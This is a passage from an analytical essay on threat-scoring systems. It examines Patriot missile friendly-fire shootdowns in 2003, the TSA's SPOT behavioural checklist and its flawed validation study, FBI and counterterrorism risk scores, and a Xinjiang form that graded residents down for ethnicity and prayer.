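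Douglass's figures support Colby on the main point. Captures and defections together outnumbered deaths by more than two to one, and he concluded that Phoenix was not, at least predominantly, an assassination programme. But he also found that killings were more closely associated than arrests or defections with operations against a specific person and with direction from a local intelligence office. People already under strong suspicion were more likely than others to be killed rather than captured. Some of the killing was therefore selective, as critics alleged.

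Colby's defence of Phoenix against the charge of assassination also weakens the programme's totals as evidence that it worked. If most of the dead died in ordinary fighting, Phoenix had not picked them out, so their deaths are weak evidence of how well it could identify the insurgency's officials, even though they counted towards its results.

The records have misled later researchers too. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) used the database to test whether strong evidence against a suspect made neutralisation more likely. It marked suspects as "confirmed" if three separate sources or one irrefutable source had identified them. Confirmed suspects appeared much less likely to be neutralised than unconfirmed ones, which would mean that the guilty were safer than the innocent. Douglass traced this result to a fault in the data. Officials had filled in the field only for suspects who were still at large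 when they were entered. When archivists' copies of the tapes were converted to a modern format, every blank became a "no", so 48,074 people entered after they had been neutralised were labelled "unconfirmed". The database does not record whether the evidence against them met the standard for confirmation.

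## The Patriot missile system in 2003: a definition of a threat that was too broad

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three airmen aboard. Patriot sorts radar tracks, not people, but its written criteria determined which aircraft its crews would fire on, and a British inquiry published the flaws in those criteria. Unlike in the Phoenix files, investigators knew for certain that the targets were friendly, so nobody could relabel the dead as enemies.

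### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks each object in the sky, and a computer labels it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so a crew that sees one approaching has reason to think it is aimed at them.

The computer assigned the label partly from how the object flew and partly from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The two codes that mattered in 2003 were Mode 1, which is unencrypted and was used by all coalition aircraft in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

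The British inquiry's account suggests that a track had to meet all of these criteria, rather than collect enough points as in a threat score. A valid Mode 4 reply would have ruled out the label "anti-radiation missile" however much the object flew like one. As with Guiora's checklist, no other sign could outweigh that one answer, but this protects an aircraft only if its reply gets through.

The crew saw the result of this sorting as a symbol on a screen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operators should then apply outside information, check the rules of engagement, and decide whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system needs a person's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

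### The loss of the Tornado

Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force strike aircraft with a pilot and a navigator, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March (2:48 a.m. on 23 March local time). It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened on the ground.

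The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired, having had about a minute to decide. Their missile hit a Tornado and killed both men aboard instantly. The inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to shoot in self-defence, but that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

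The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know about the fault and could not follow the procedures for flying home with a broken transponder.

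The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. It also left the crew without the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The operators therefore lacked most of the outside information they were supposed to apply, and had little to check the computer's label against except the data that had produced it.

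According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, alongside the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and the planning of air routes. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail, and a rule that depends on every one of them working will eventually kill somebody.

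### A description that fits too much

Patriot's programmers based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent towards its base. The inquiry called the criteria "very broad" and said they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Ministry of Defence did not publish the criteria, but an invented example shows how such criteria can become too broad. Suppose one missile flies fast and dives steeply, while another flies slowly and descends gently. To catch both, a programmer might accept any speed between their two speeds and any angle between their two angles. The criteria then also cover slow, steep descents, which neither missile makes but a landing aircraft might. Each new type of missile can widen the ranges and add more combinations that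 no missile has flown.

A threat definition can become too broad without anyone making an error. Each addition is sensible, because some army owns the missile it describes. But the additions can also make the definition match other things, including friendly aircraft, and a programmer who works only from a catalogue of missiles won't see this. Someone has to test the definition against a large sample of friendly flights, including aircraft landing at the nearest base. The same problem motivates proposals to limit what a weapon may be set to recognise.

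### What no answer means

A reply to an IFF query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An enemy missile will not answer, but neither will a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or one whose code the battery has not loaded. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explained that question-and-answer systems identify only friends. Where the United States controls the air, it added, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own, so silence would "probably not be justification to fire".

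The precision formula from the first section shows how much silence proves. Let *N* be the number of friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, *m* the share of them that give no reply, and *q* the share whose flight fits the missile description. If real missiles are always silent and always fit, and if silence and flight path are unrelated among friendly aircraft, the formula reduces to

*p* = 1 / (1 + *N* × *m* × *q*)

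The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, supplied a realistic value for *N*. Its task force on Patriot reported that 30 days of war included about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Friendly aircraft that give no reply | 10% fit the description | 1% fit | 0.1% fit |
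|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 1% | 11% | 56% |

Each cell gives the probability that a flagged track is a missile. A broad description and unreliable transponders multiply each other's effects, so either fault does less damage when the other is small. In 2003 both faults were serious.

The task force found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that described one kind of failure, in which so many systems queried the same aircraft during earlier tests that their transponders became overloaded. Missing replies were therefore likely to become more common as the airspace filled with friendly aircraft and systems querying them, which is when a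 missing reply is the weakest evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Querying the Tornado again would not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot reply.

Patriot rarely fired on friendly aircraft, but those errors made up a large share of its engagements. Hawley counted 11 engagements during the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. With 41,000 flights, that is one error in about 20,000 flights, but nearly one in five engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly reasoned that, with some 60 Patriot units in the field, there could have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

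### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery did the same and concluded that it was itself the target. These reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

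Hawley, whose laboratory later studied the shootings for the Army, wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, with no object at the position shown. The Patriot missile flew towards that position, switched on its own seeker, and found White's aircraft instead. If so, nobody had matched the F/A-18 to an over-broad description, and the case is poor evidence about the criteria. It is better evidence about agreement between observers. Two radars that suffer the same interference can both report a missile, and the second report then adds little, much as the scoring in Vietnam counted the same fact twice through two related questions about one hamlet.

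Accounts of the order to fire also differ. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch. By Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the battalion said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so taking the launchers off standby was enough to make the first available one fire as soon as it was ready.

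NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had broken launch procedures, though the official summary gave no details. Hawley thought that the crews had followed their training and that an Army board was judging in hindsight when it recommended reprimanding the officer. Central Command decided against any punishment.

In a third incident, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and its radar had misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it.

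### Criteria from other wars

Like the worldwide catalogue of missiles, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from a different setting. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, in a war where any delay might be fatal and few people would worry about a mistaken launch. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind, where the computer is much more likely to mislabel something.

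Army guidance at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too quickly for people to handle each step of an engagement. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and for the next 12 years it trained the officers who ran Patriot mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. In a 2003 briefing, it admitted that their ability to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion, finding that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a sky full of coalition aircraft.

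Even the rule about silence once made sense. Armies traditionally reserved strips of airspace for anti-aircraft missiles and kept friendly aircraft out, so a crew could treat anything that entered as hostile. In such a strip *N* is close to zero, and a missing reply adds little to what the crew already know. But near Ali Al Salem, the published procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or how far they could shoot. The Tornado was flying at the specified speed and height when it came within range.

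### The cost of narrower criteria

Patriot's designers had a reason to define the threat broadly. An army cannot be sure what its enemy has bought or modified, and a missile that doesn't fit the definition may reach the radar. It could kill the crew and leave the troops behind them open to ballistic missiles, which in 2003 the coalition feared might carry chemical weapons. Such a false negative would kill more people than the two who died in the Tornado.

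In *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the same study, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) drew the trade-off as a curve. As precautions become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere between the extremes. After the Gulf War, some people alleged that strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape, and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon thought a surface-to-air missile was the more likely cause.

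The danger to the crew justifies some false alarms, but not an unlimited number. Under the cost formula from the first section, if losing a battery is three times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire when the probability of a missile exceeds 25%. In the middle row of the table above, where 5% of aircraft give no reply, the crew could fire if the description it uses fits 1% of friendly flights, but not if it fits 10%.

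The British inquiry's criticism still holds against this defence because the inquiry called for criteria that fitted Iraq, where the coalition had information about the weapons it faced, not for narrow criteria everywhere. Fitting the list to the enemy removes false alarms with little loss of protection as long as the intelligence is right. If it is wrong, the crew may have no protection from a missile that nobody expected, a risk the inquiry's summary does not discuss. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile that Patriot engaged in the war, although the crew that destroyed the Tornado thought they were shooting at one.

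### What changed

British commanders concentrated on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and a check after take-off in which a controller queries each aircraft and confirms the reply. These measures make it less likely that an aircraft will fail to reply, and they let a crew know when theirs is not replying, but they do not change how a Patriot computer classifies an aircraft that does not reply. None of the recommendations in the published summary concerned the classification criteria, although British liaison officers were to follow up on what the Americans did.

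The strongest response was to take the decision to fire away from the batteries. After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested. In 1991, American commanders had similarly forbidden Patriot to engage aircraft at all. Ground-based missiles shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, although many flew through areas the Army was defending, but Patriot also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft.

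The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and changing software, displays and training so that operators had more control. The Army added checks before launch and began teaching crews to question the computer's labels. But by Hawley's account in 2017, it had not lengthened training much and still moved people out of the job before they became expert. When testers departed from the script and gave crews situations they had not trained for, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred.

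## The American airport checklist: points for nervous behaviour

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, spent years giving points to travellers who seemed nervous. Officers acted on the totals by searching people and calling the police, not by killing anyone. The programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), is useful here because much of it is public. Somebody leaked its points, and government auditors tested whether they worked, whereas the Ministry of Defence never published Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile.

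By 2012 SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million since 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, audited SPOT.

### Two thresholds

Officers worked in pairs near the security checkpoint queue. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), they memorised every sign on the list with its points, and added up the points in their heads as they watched. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. A sign was supposed to count only if it stood out from what was normal at that airport. Officers also chatted with people in the queue, and this usually settled their doubts.

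If a passenger's total reached the first threshold, the officers sent that person and any travelling companions for a search and an informal interview. Staff patted them down and searched their bags while the officers checked their documents and kept adding points. This took 13 minutes on average, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). If the total passed a second, higher threshold, or if the search turned up something serious such as a forged document, the officers called the police. The police could decline to come, or they could question the passenger, check for outstanding warrants, or make an arrest.

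Both officers had to agree that a passenger had passed the first threshold, but they did not have to see the same signs. GAO's public reports leave out the thresholds, so suppose the first was 4 points. One officer might count a penetrating stare and a rigid posture, at 2 points each. The other might count arrogance at 2, and whistling and fidgeting at 1 each. Both would reach 4 points, but neither would have confirmed any sign the other saw.

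### What the points assumed

The news site The Intercept obtained the score sheet from a source who was worried about the programme's quality. It described the sheet as a 92-point checklist, while GAO counted 94 signs in the 2011 procedures. These are some of the values it published:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Fidgeting; whistling; sweaty palms | +1 each |
| Arrogance; a cold, penetrating stare; rigid posture | +2 each |
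| Appearing to be in disguise | +3 |
| Woman over 55 | −1 |
| Man aged 65 or more | −1 |
| Apparent married couple, both over 55 | −2 |

The sheet also listed trembling, a bobbing Adam's apple and arriving late for a flight. For passengers already pulled aside, it added unusual possessions, such as almanacs or many prepaid phones, and supposed signs of deception, such as fast blinking.

By these values, a man who whistles, fidgets and has sweaty palms scores the same as a man in disguise. Someone afraid of flying may well fidget, sweat and tremble, and the sheet counts that one fear several times, much as the hamlet scores in Vietnam counted related answers twice.

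From the deductions, whoever wrote the sheet evidently pictured a terrorist as fairly young, more likely a man than a woman, and travelling without a spouse. Women got their deduction at an age ten years younger than men, which assumes that men stay dangerous for longer. The deduction for couples was two points, enough to cancel the score for a penetrating stare. It assumes that an attacker would not bring a spouse or anyone who could pass for one, and it requires the officer to guess by looking how old two people are and whether they are married.

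The assumption about age has some basis, since older people commit less violence of most kinds. TSA told The Intercept that officers referred passengers "based only on observable behaviors", but age and marriage are not behaviours. TSA's procedures generally forbade officers to consider race or religion, while the form used in Xinjiang, described in the next section, openly scored both.

TSA officials told GAO that they had used professional judgement to develop the point system, with advice from outside experts and a working group of law enforcement officials. Other agencies, such as the FBI and the Secret Service, taught their staff to watch behaviour as one skill among many and did not score it. TSA added points to make the process more objective. Paul Ekman, a psychologist whose research on emotions TSA cited in support of the list, reviewed the scoring and watched the officers at work.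 He said it was not clear that the signs and points could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research to find out.

TSA put the programme into airports before testing it. It said it needed to address threats that other security measures might miss, and that no comparable large programme anywhere had been rigorously validated. Urgency is a fair reason to start early, but a weaker one for growing to 3,000 officers before any results were in.

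### Discretion behind the checklist

A former manager of behaviour detection officers told The Intercept that nearly every passenger would show several of the listed signs, and that officers used the sheet to justify stopping people they already found suspicious. The manager was anonymous and plainly hostile to the programme, but the criticism is plausible. The sheet lists more than 90 signs, many of them ordinary, so officers can decide on other grounds whether to search someone, then usually find enough points to justify a search or overlook signs to avoid one.

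GAO's figures are consistent with this. It compared 2,199 officers at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012. They averaged 1.6 referrals per 160 hours of work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals in the two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than experience, age, education or anything else GAO could measure. TSA suggested that airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the police respond. That may be true, but TSA could not supply the data GAO needed to check it.

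GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers, and 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Officials at TSA headquarters agreed. TSA could have tested how much this mattered by having several officers score the same video of passengers and comparing their totals. The agency could have done this before the first deployment, since the test doesn't require any of the passengers to be terrorists, but it planned such a study for 2014.

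When a rule leaves officers this much discretion, other influences can decide who gets searched. Five of the 25 officers said that colleagues at their airport chose passengers by race, national origin or appearance; the other 20 had not seen this. GAO did not verify these accounts. An internal inquiry at Newark found no proof of a quota for referrals, but officers there widely believed that more referrals led to promotion, a milder form of the pressure on Phoenix's district offices. The inquiry also concluded that a manager had directed some profiling, and TSA fired the manager. In Boston, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, found no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

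GAO tried to settle the question from the records but could not, because the referral database had no field for race. Even a complete record of points would not have settled it, since it would show what an officer noticed about a passenger but not why the officer was watching that passenger.

### The validation study

In 2007 DHS hired a contractor to find out whether the score sheet identified high-risk passengers. The study was finished in April 2011. Its first part examined 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010 to see which signs were associated with bad outcomes. The second part, at 43 airports, compared 23,265 passengers referred under SPOT with 71,589 whom officers were supposed to pick at random.

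The study counted passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents, had a serious prohibited or illegal item, or were arrested. Of the 41 signs it analysed, 14 were more common among high-risk passengers. It reported no consistent link between the other 27 and any of these outcomes.

GAO objected first to the data. Officers learned 94 signs, but for each passenger they could enter only eight behaviours, six signs of deception and four types of prohibited item in the database. If a passenger showed ten behaviours, the officer had to leave two out, and nobody knows how officers chose which. The database also lacked basic checks for errors. The contractor used the data even though GAO had warned in 2010 that such data could not support this kind of analysis.

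GAO then repeated the analysis on the full set of referrals. It found 18 signs linked to a bad outcome, slightly more than the contractor had, but also 20 that were less common among high-risk passengers. Only five of the 41 signs showed no link, so two must be in both groups, linked positively to one outcome and negatively to another. Chance is unlikely to explain so many links, because testing 41 signs against four outcome measures makes 164 comparisons, of which about eight would look significant by luck alone. If the results are right, officers were adding points for signs that should have lowered suspicion.

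The negative results are weaker evidence than they appear, however, because the data covered only people whom officers had already referred. Suppose that disguises sometimes go with forged papers, and that sweating, fidgeting and whistling are unrelated to them. Officers refer some passengers for a disguise and others for the three nervous signs together. Among those referred, the nervous passengers will have forged papers less often than the rest, even though honest and dishonest travellers in the queue are equally likely to show these signs. A worthless sign, which deserves no point, can therefore look like a sign of innocence when everyone in the sample has passed a threshold.

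### Why SPOT seemed to beat random selection

SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. A DHS official told Congress that the figure was nine.

Much of SPOT's advantage in arrests probably came from the design of the comparison. A passenger referred under SPOT started the search with enough points to pass the first threshold, while one chosen at random started with few or none. Both needed the same total before officers called the police. With invented thresholds of 4 and 6, the SPOT passenger needed 2 more points and the random passenger needed up to 6. Officers therefore called the police about many more of the SPOT passengers, which created more chances for arrests.

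The reasons for the arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger who was arrested had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither. Police arrested them for outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry. Police find a warrant only if they look the person up, so if they are called whenever a passenger scores high enough, they will find warrants even if the score has nothing to do with them. GAO noted that when the study left arrests out, it found SPOT only slightly more likely than random selection to catch forged papers and prohibited items. This is hard to reconcile with a lowest estimate of four times, unless both rates were so small that even a fourfold difference seemed slight.

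The officers also knew which passengers were in the random group, and may have searched them less thoroughly. Some officers did not pick passengers at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind and chose the passenger in that place in the queue. At others, local managers excluded types of people they thought it unreasonable to search, which probably removed some of the most harmless travellers from the random group. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months. 61% of the random searches took place between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches, and summer travellers may differ from others.

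These errors would not all have biased the results in the same direction. Leaving harmless people out of the random group would have made SPOT look worse, while searching that group carelessly would have made it look better. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether SPOT worked.

### Arrests in place of attackers

A better-run study would still have measured the wrong outcomes. Attackers were too rare to test against, so the contractor used forged papers, contraband and arrests instead. The signs were already proxies for an intention to do harm, and these outcomes were proxies for the people who had it, so researchers could find a link between the two without learning anything about terrorists.

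Correlations do not carry over from one link to the next as readily as one might expect. Let *a* be the correlation between a sign and an arrest, and *b* the correlation between being arrested and being an attacker. The correlation between the sign and being an attacker can then lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are positive, the result is sure to be positive only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. If both are .7, for example, the result could still be slightly below zero. In an airport, *b* must be close to zero, because hardly anyone the police arrest there is an attacker. The arrest figures therefore put almost no limit on how well or badly a sign identifies attackers.

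The link is also doubtful for practical reasons. A smuggler wants to get through the airport and go home, and is afraid of being caught, while a suicide bomber may be calm or frightened of something else. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, made the same objection in 2008. According to GAO, JASON found that studies of this kind wrongly count catching drug smugglers or people with warrants as success in catching terrorists.

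TSA knew that it had not established the connection. Its 2012 plan for measuring performance called for a justification for using these outcomes as "proxies of actual terrorists", though TSA did not expect to measure the relationship precisely. By its own rating, TSA had collected no data on this. The same plan proposed sending actors through security with a hidden item or a task to carry out and counting how many the officers noticed, but TSA had not begun these tests either. An actor's fear differs from a bomber's, but the tests would at least have given an estimate of false negatives, which arrests cannot provide.

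Over the two years and 49 airports that GAO examined, officers made about 61,000 referrals for a search. They passed about 8,700 of these (14%) to the police, who arrested 365 people, or 4% of the police referrals and 0.6% of the searches. The database allowed six reasons for an arrest, including drugs, warrants and undeclared currency, but had no separate category for terrorism. The arrests do not show that the checklist found any attackers. The low arrest rate alone does not prove that the checklist is bad, because attackers are so rare that, by the precision formula in the first section, even a much better one would flag almost only innocent people.

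Officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for possible ties to terrorism, but they could not document the number and rarely learned the outcome. As examples, they gave GAO three reports of travellers carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. The police let all of them go to their flights.

### Fear, lies and the agency's reply

Nobody could test the signs on terrorists, and research on deception gave them little support. GAO reviewed four analyses that together covered more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. Observers correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to lying. A separate 2007 analysis that GAO also cited found that people tend to move less when they lie, contrary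 to general belief.

One study had tested a similar programme at an airport in another country. Passengers chosen for their behaviour went on to further questioning more often than passengers chosen at random. When the researchers compared the first group with people who looked like them, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the original difference came more from profiling than from observing behaviour. The sample was small, but the study suggests how a behavioural checklist can appear to work when officers are really choosing by appearance.

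DHS rejected GAO's conclusions. It argued that most of this research dealt with low-stakes lies, usually in laboratories, whereas SPOT was meant for situations with grave consequences, such as suicide attacks. It said that officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, not for lies, and that GAO had ignored what officers learned by talking to passengers. It also cited unpublished government research and a 2013 report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, saw value in behavioural signs as part of a larger system.

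The point about laboratories has some merit, since a person who expects to die within hours may behave differently from someone telling a small lie in an experiment. GAO answered that its sources included serious cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and that the RAND report dealt with different indicators, including data from mobile phones. Conversation might also have helped, but under the procedures officers interviewed people after picking them for a search.

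The argument about fear weakens the case for the programme more than it helps. If SPOT detected only fear and stress, DHS needed evidence that frightened passengers were more likely than others to be attackers. Airports are full of people who are frightened of flying or about to miss a plane. In its letter, DHS quoted the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, which had found that evidence linking outward signs to mental states was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for highly complex states. The quotation ended just before the Council gave terrorist intent as an example of a highly complex state.

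GAO recommended that DHS limit funding for behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence that it worked. DHS refused, partly because it was already revising the list, and partly because more than 97% of the budget paid for staff, so cuts would mean fewer officers.

### What happened to the programme

The revised list had 36 signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of them. The signs in use included the way a person swallowed and how wide their eyes were open, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* (2017).

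TSA had cited 178 sources in support of the new list. GAO classed 137 of them as news or opinion, in a passage quoted by the technology site Techdirt, and found valid evidence in only three. Those three could support at most eight signs. Even for those eight, a score would not have been justified, because evidence for a sign does not show how many points it should carry or whether those points should be added to the points for other signs.

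By then the programme had shrunk to about 2,400 officers and $186 million, according to BuzzFeed. In another audit that year, GAO found that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection. GAO repeated its advice to limit the programme's funding. Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* reports that TSA responded to this pressure by moving to cut funding for most of the programme.

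### Scoring families and suspects

A May 2014 guide from the National Counterterrorism Center proposed a similar method for use outside airports. It suggested that police, teachers and social workers rate people from one to five on factors such as hopelessness and connection to a group identity. They would also rate families on how closely parents and children had bonded, and communities on their access to health care. A low rating meant a high risk of violent extremism. The Intercept, which obtained the guide, quoted Mike German, a former FBI agent, who called the criteria "subjective and specious". The criteria leave even more to the rater's judgement than SPOT did, since two teachers can agree more easily on whether a boy is sweating than on how well he has bonded with his father.

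The FBI's version had a better statistical basis. From the autumn of 2015, agents on counterterrorism cases answered 48 questions about a suspect, and a program turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100 for commitment to violent ideology and for the likelihood of an attack. According to The Intercept, which also obtained this document, the program compared each suspect with past suspects, including both those who had turned to violence and those who had not. The FBI could therefore fit its weights to real cases, while TSA had only its officials' judgement. Agents also used the questions on people already under investigation, and attackers should be less rare in that group than in an airport queue.

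Some questions were about obvious warning signs, such as trying to get bomb-making materials. Others were about using encryption, playing paintball, going on camping trips, or suffering a recent loss or humiliation. Agents also had to judge whether a suspect's beliefs had become more extreme, and a statistical method cannot make that judgment objective. The document warned that a high score did not prove someone would act, but it allowed officials to use scores to decide where to put their resources.

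Comparing suspects with other suspects also limits what the weights can mean. A question may help separate violent extremists from non-violent ones and still be useless for picking either out of the general public. Michael Jensen, who co-wrote a study of about 1,400 extremists, doubted that anyone would find a simple checklist for predicting violence. He said the risk factors that researchers kept finding were "present in the lives of millions of people who will never radicalize".

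## Xinjiang: a form that took points off for ethnicity and prayer

In 2017, officials in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, used a points form to grade residents by how far the state could trust them. A low grade could lead to detention, not to an attack, but the case is relevant to lethal scoring because the form's criteria openly showed the values behind them. Residents lost points for belonging to one ethnic group and for praying every day. The airport checklist also relied on assumptions about who was likely to attack, but readers had to infer them from the deductions for older people and married couples.

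The form took points off for being Uyghur, a mostly Muslim people of about 10 million who speak a Turkic language. From late 2016 the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims without trial in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that up to a million people were held.

### Ten traits at ten points each

Each resident started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of the following: being Uyghur, being aged 15 to 55, being unemployed, holding a passport, praying daily, having religious knowledge, having visited any of 26 listed countries, having returned late from abroad, having foreign ties, and teaching one's children at home. A score of 80 or more meant "safe", 50 to 70 "average", and below 50 "unsafe".

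Accounts differ on what counted as foreign ties. The Economist's *China has turned Xinjiang into a police state like no other* describes the criterion as having relatives abroad, while other translations use "contacts" or an "association" with a foreign country. The wider wording would also cover a trader with one customer in Kazakhstan.

Two copies of the form became public by separate routes. A neighbourhood committee in Urumqi, the regional capital, circulated the first on 10 July 2017, with scores for 13 named residents. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk*, an official in the district's ethnic and religious affairs committee confirmed that the sheet was genuine. His office had checked the religious entries against its own findings before stamping the sheet, and other neighbourhood committees had brought in their own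 lists. The American government funds Radio Free Asia, so its reports on China call for some caution, but the second copy supports this report.

Tahir Hamut Izgil, a Uyghur poet and film-maker, took that second copy with him when he fled in 2017. The University of British Columbia now archives it. Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Population Data Collection Forms 人口信息采集表* lists the same ten criteria, deductions and cut-offs, and translates the grades as "trustworthy", "ordinary" and "untrustworthy". The project describes the form as compulsory throughout Xinjiang, though both copies come from Urumqi.

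### How a harmless man becomes "unsafe"

One of the 13 residents was Ibrahim Ismail, aged 85. He lost points for being Uyghur, holding a passport, praying daily, having religious knowledge and visiting a listed country. He finished on 50, the lowest score that still counted as average. Suppose he had been 50 years old, with everything else the same:

| Fact about the resident | Points lost | Score |
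|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10 | 90 |
| Holds a passport | 10 | 80 |
| Prays daily | 10 | 70 |
| Has religious knowledge | 10 | 60 |
| Has visited a listed country | 10 | 50 |
| Aged 15 to 55 | 10 | 40 (unsafe) |

This score is illustrative, since nobody on the sheet scored below 50. The man's age is the only invented detail. He has not hurt or threatened anyone, and a single pilgrimage to Mecca could explain both the passport and the listed country.

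A Uyghur of working age effectively started at 80 points, so one more deduction was enough to lower his grade to average. Misir Emet, aged 29, scored 70 because he was also out of work. An average grade may not have kept people safe. Izgil recalled a rumour in Urumqi that officials were sending "ordinary" residents to the camps as well as "untrustworthy" ones.

The form had no criterion for violence, weapons or contact with an armed group. A 30-year-old Uyghur who was building a bomb but had a job, no passport and no visible religion would have scored 80 and counted as safe.

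### What equal weights decide

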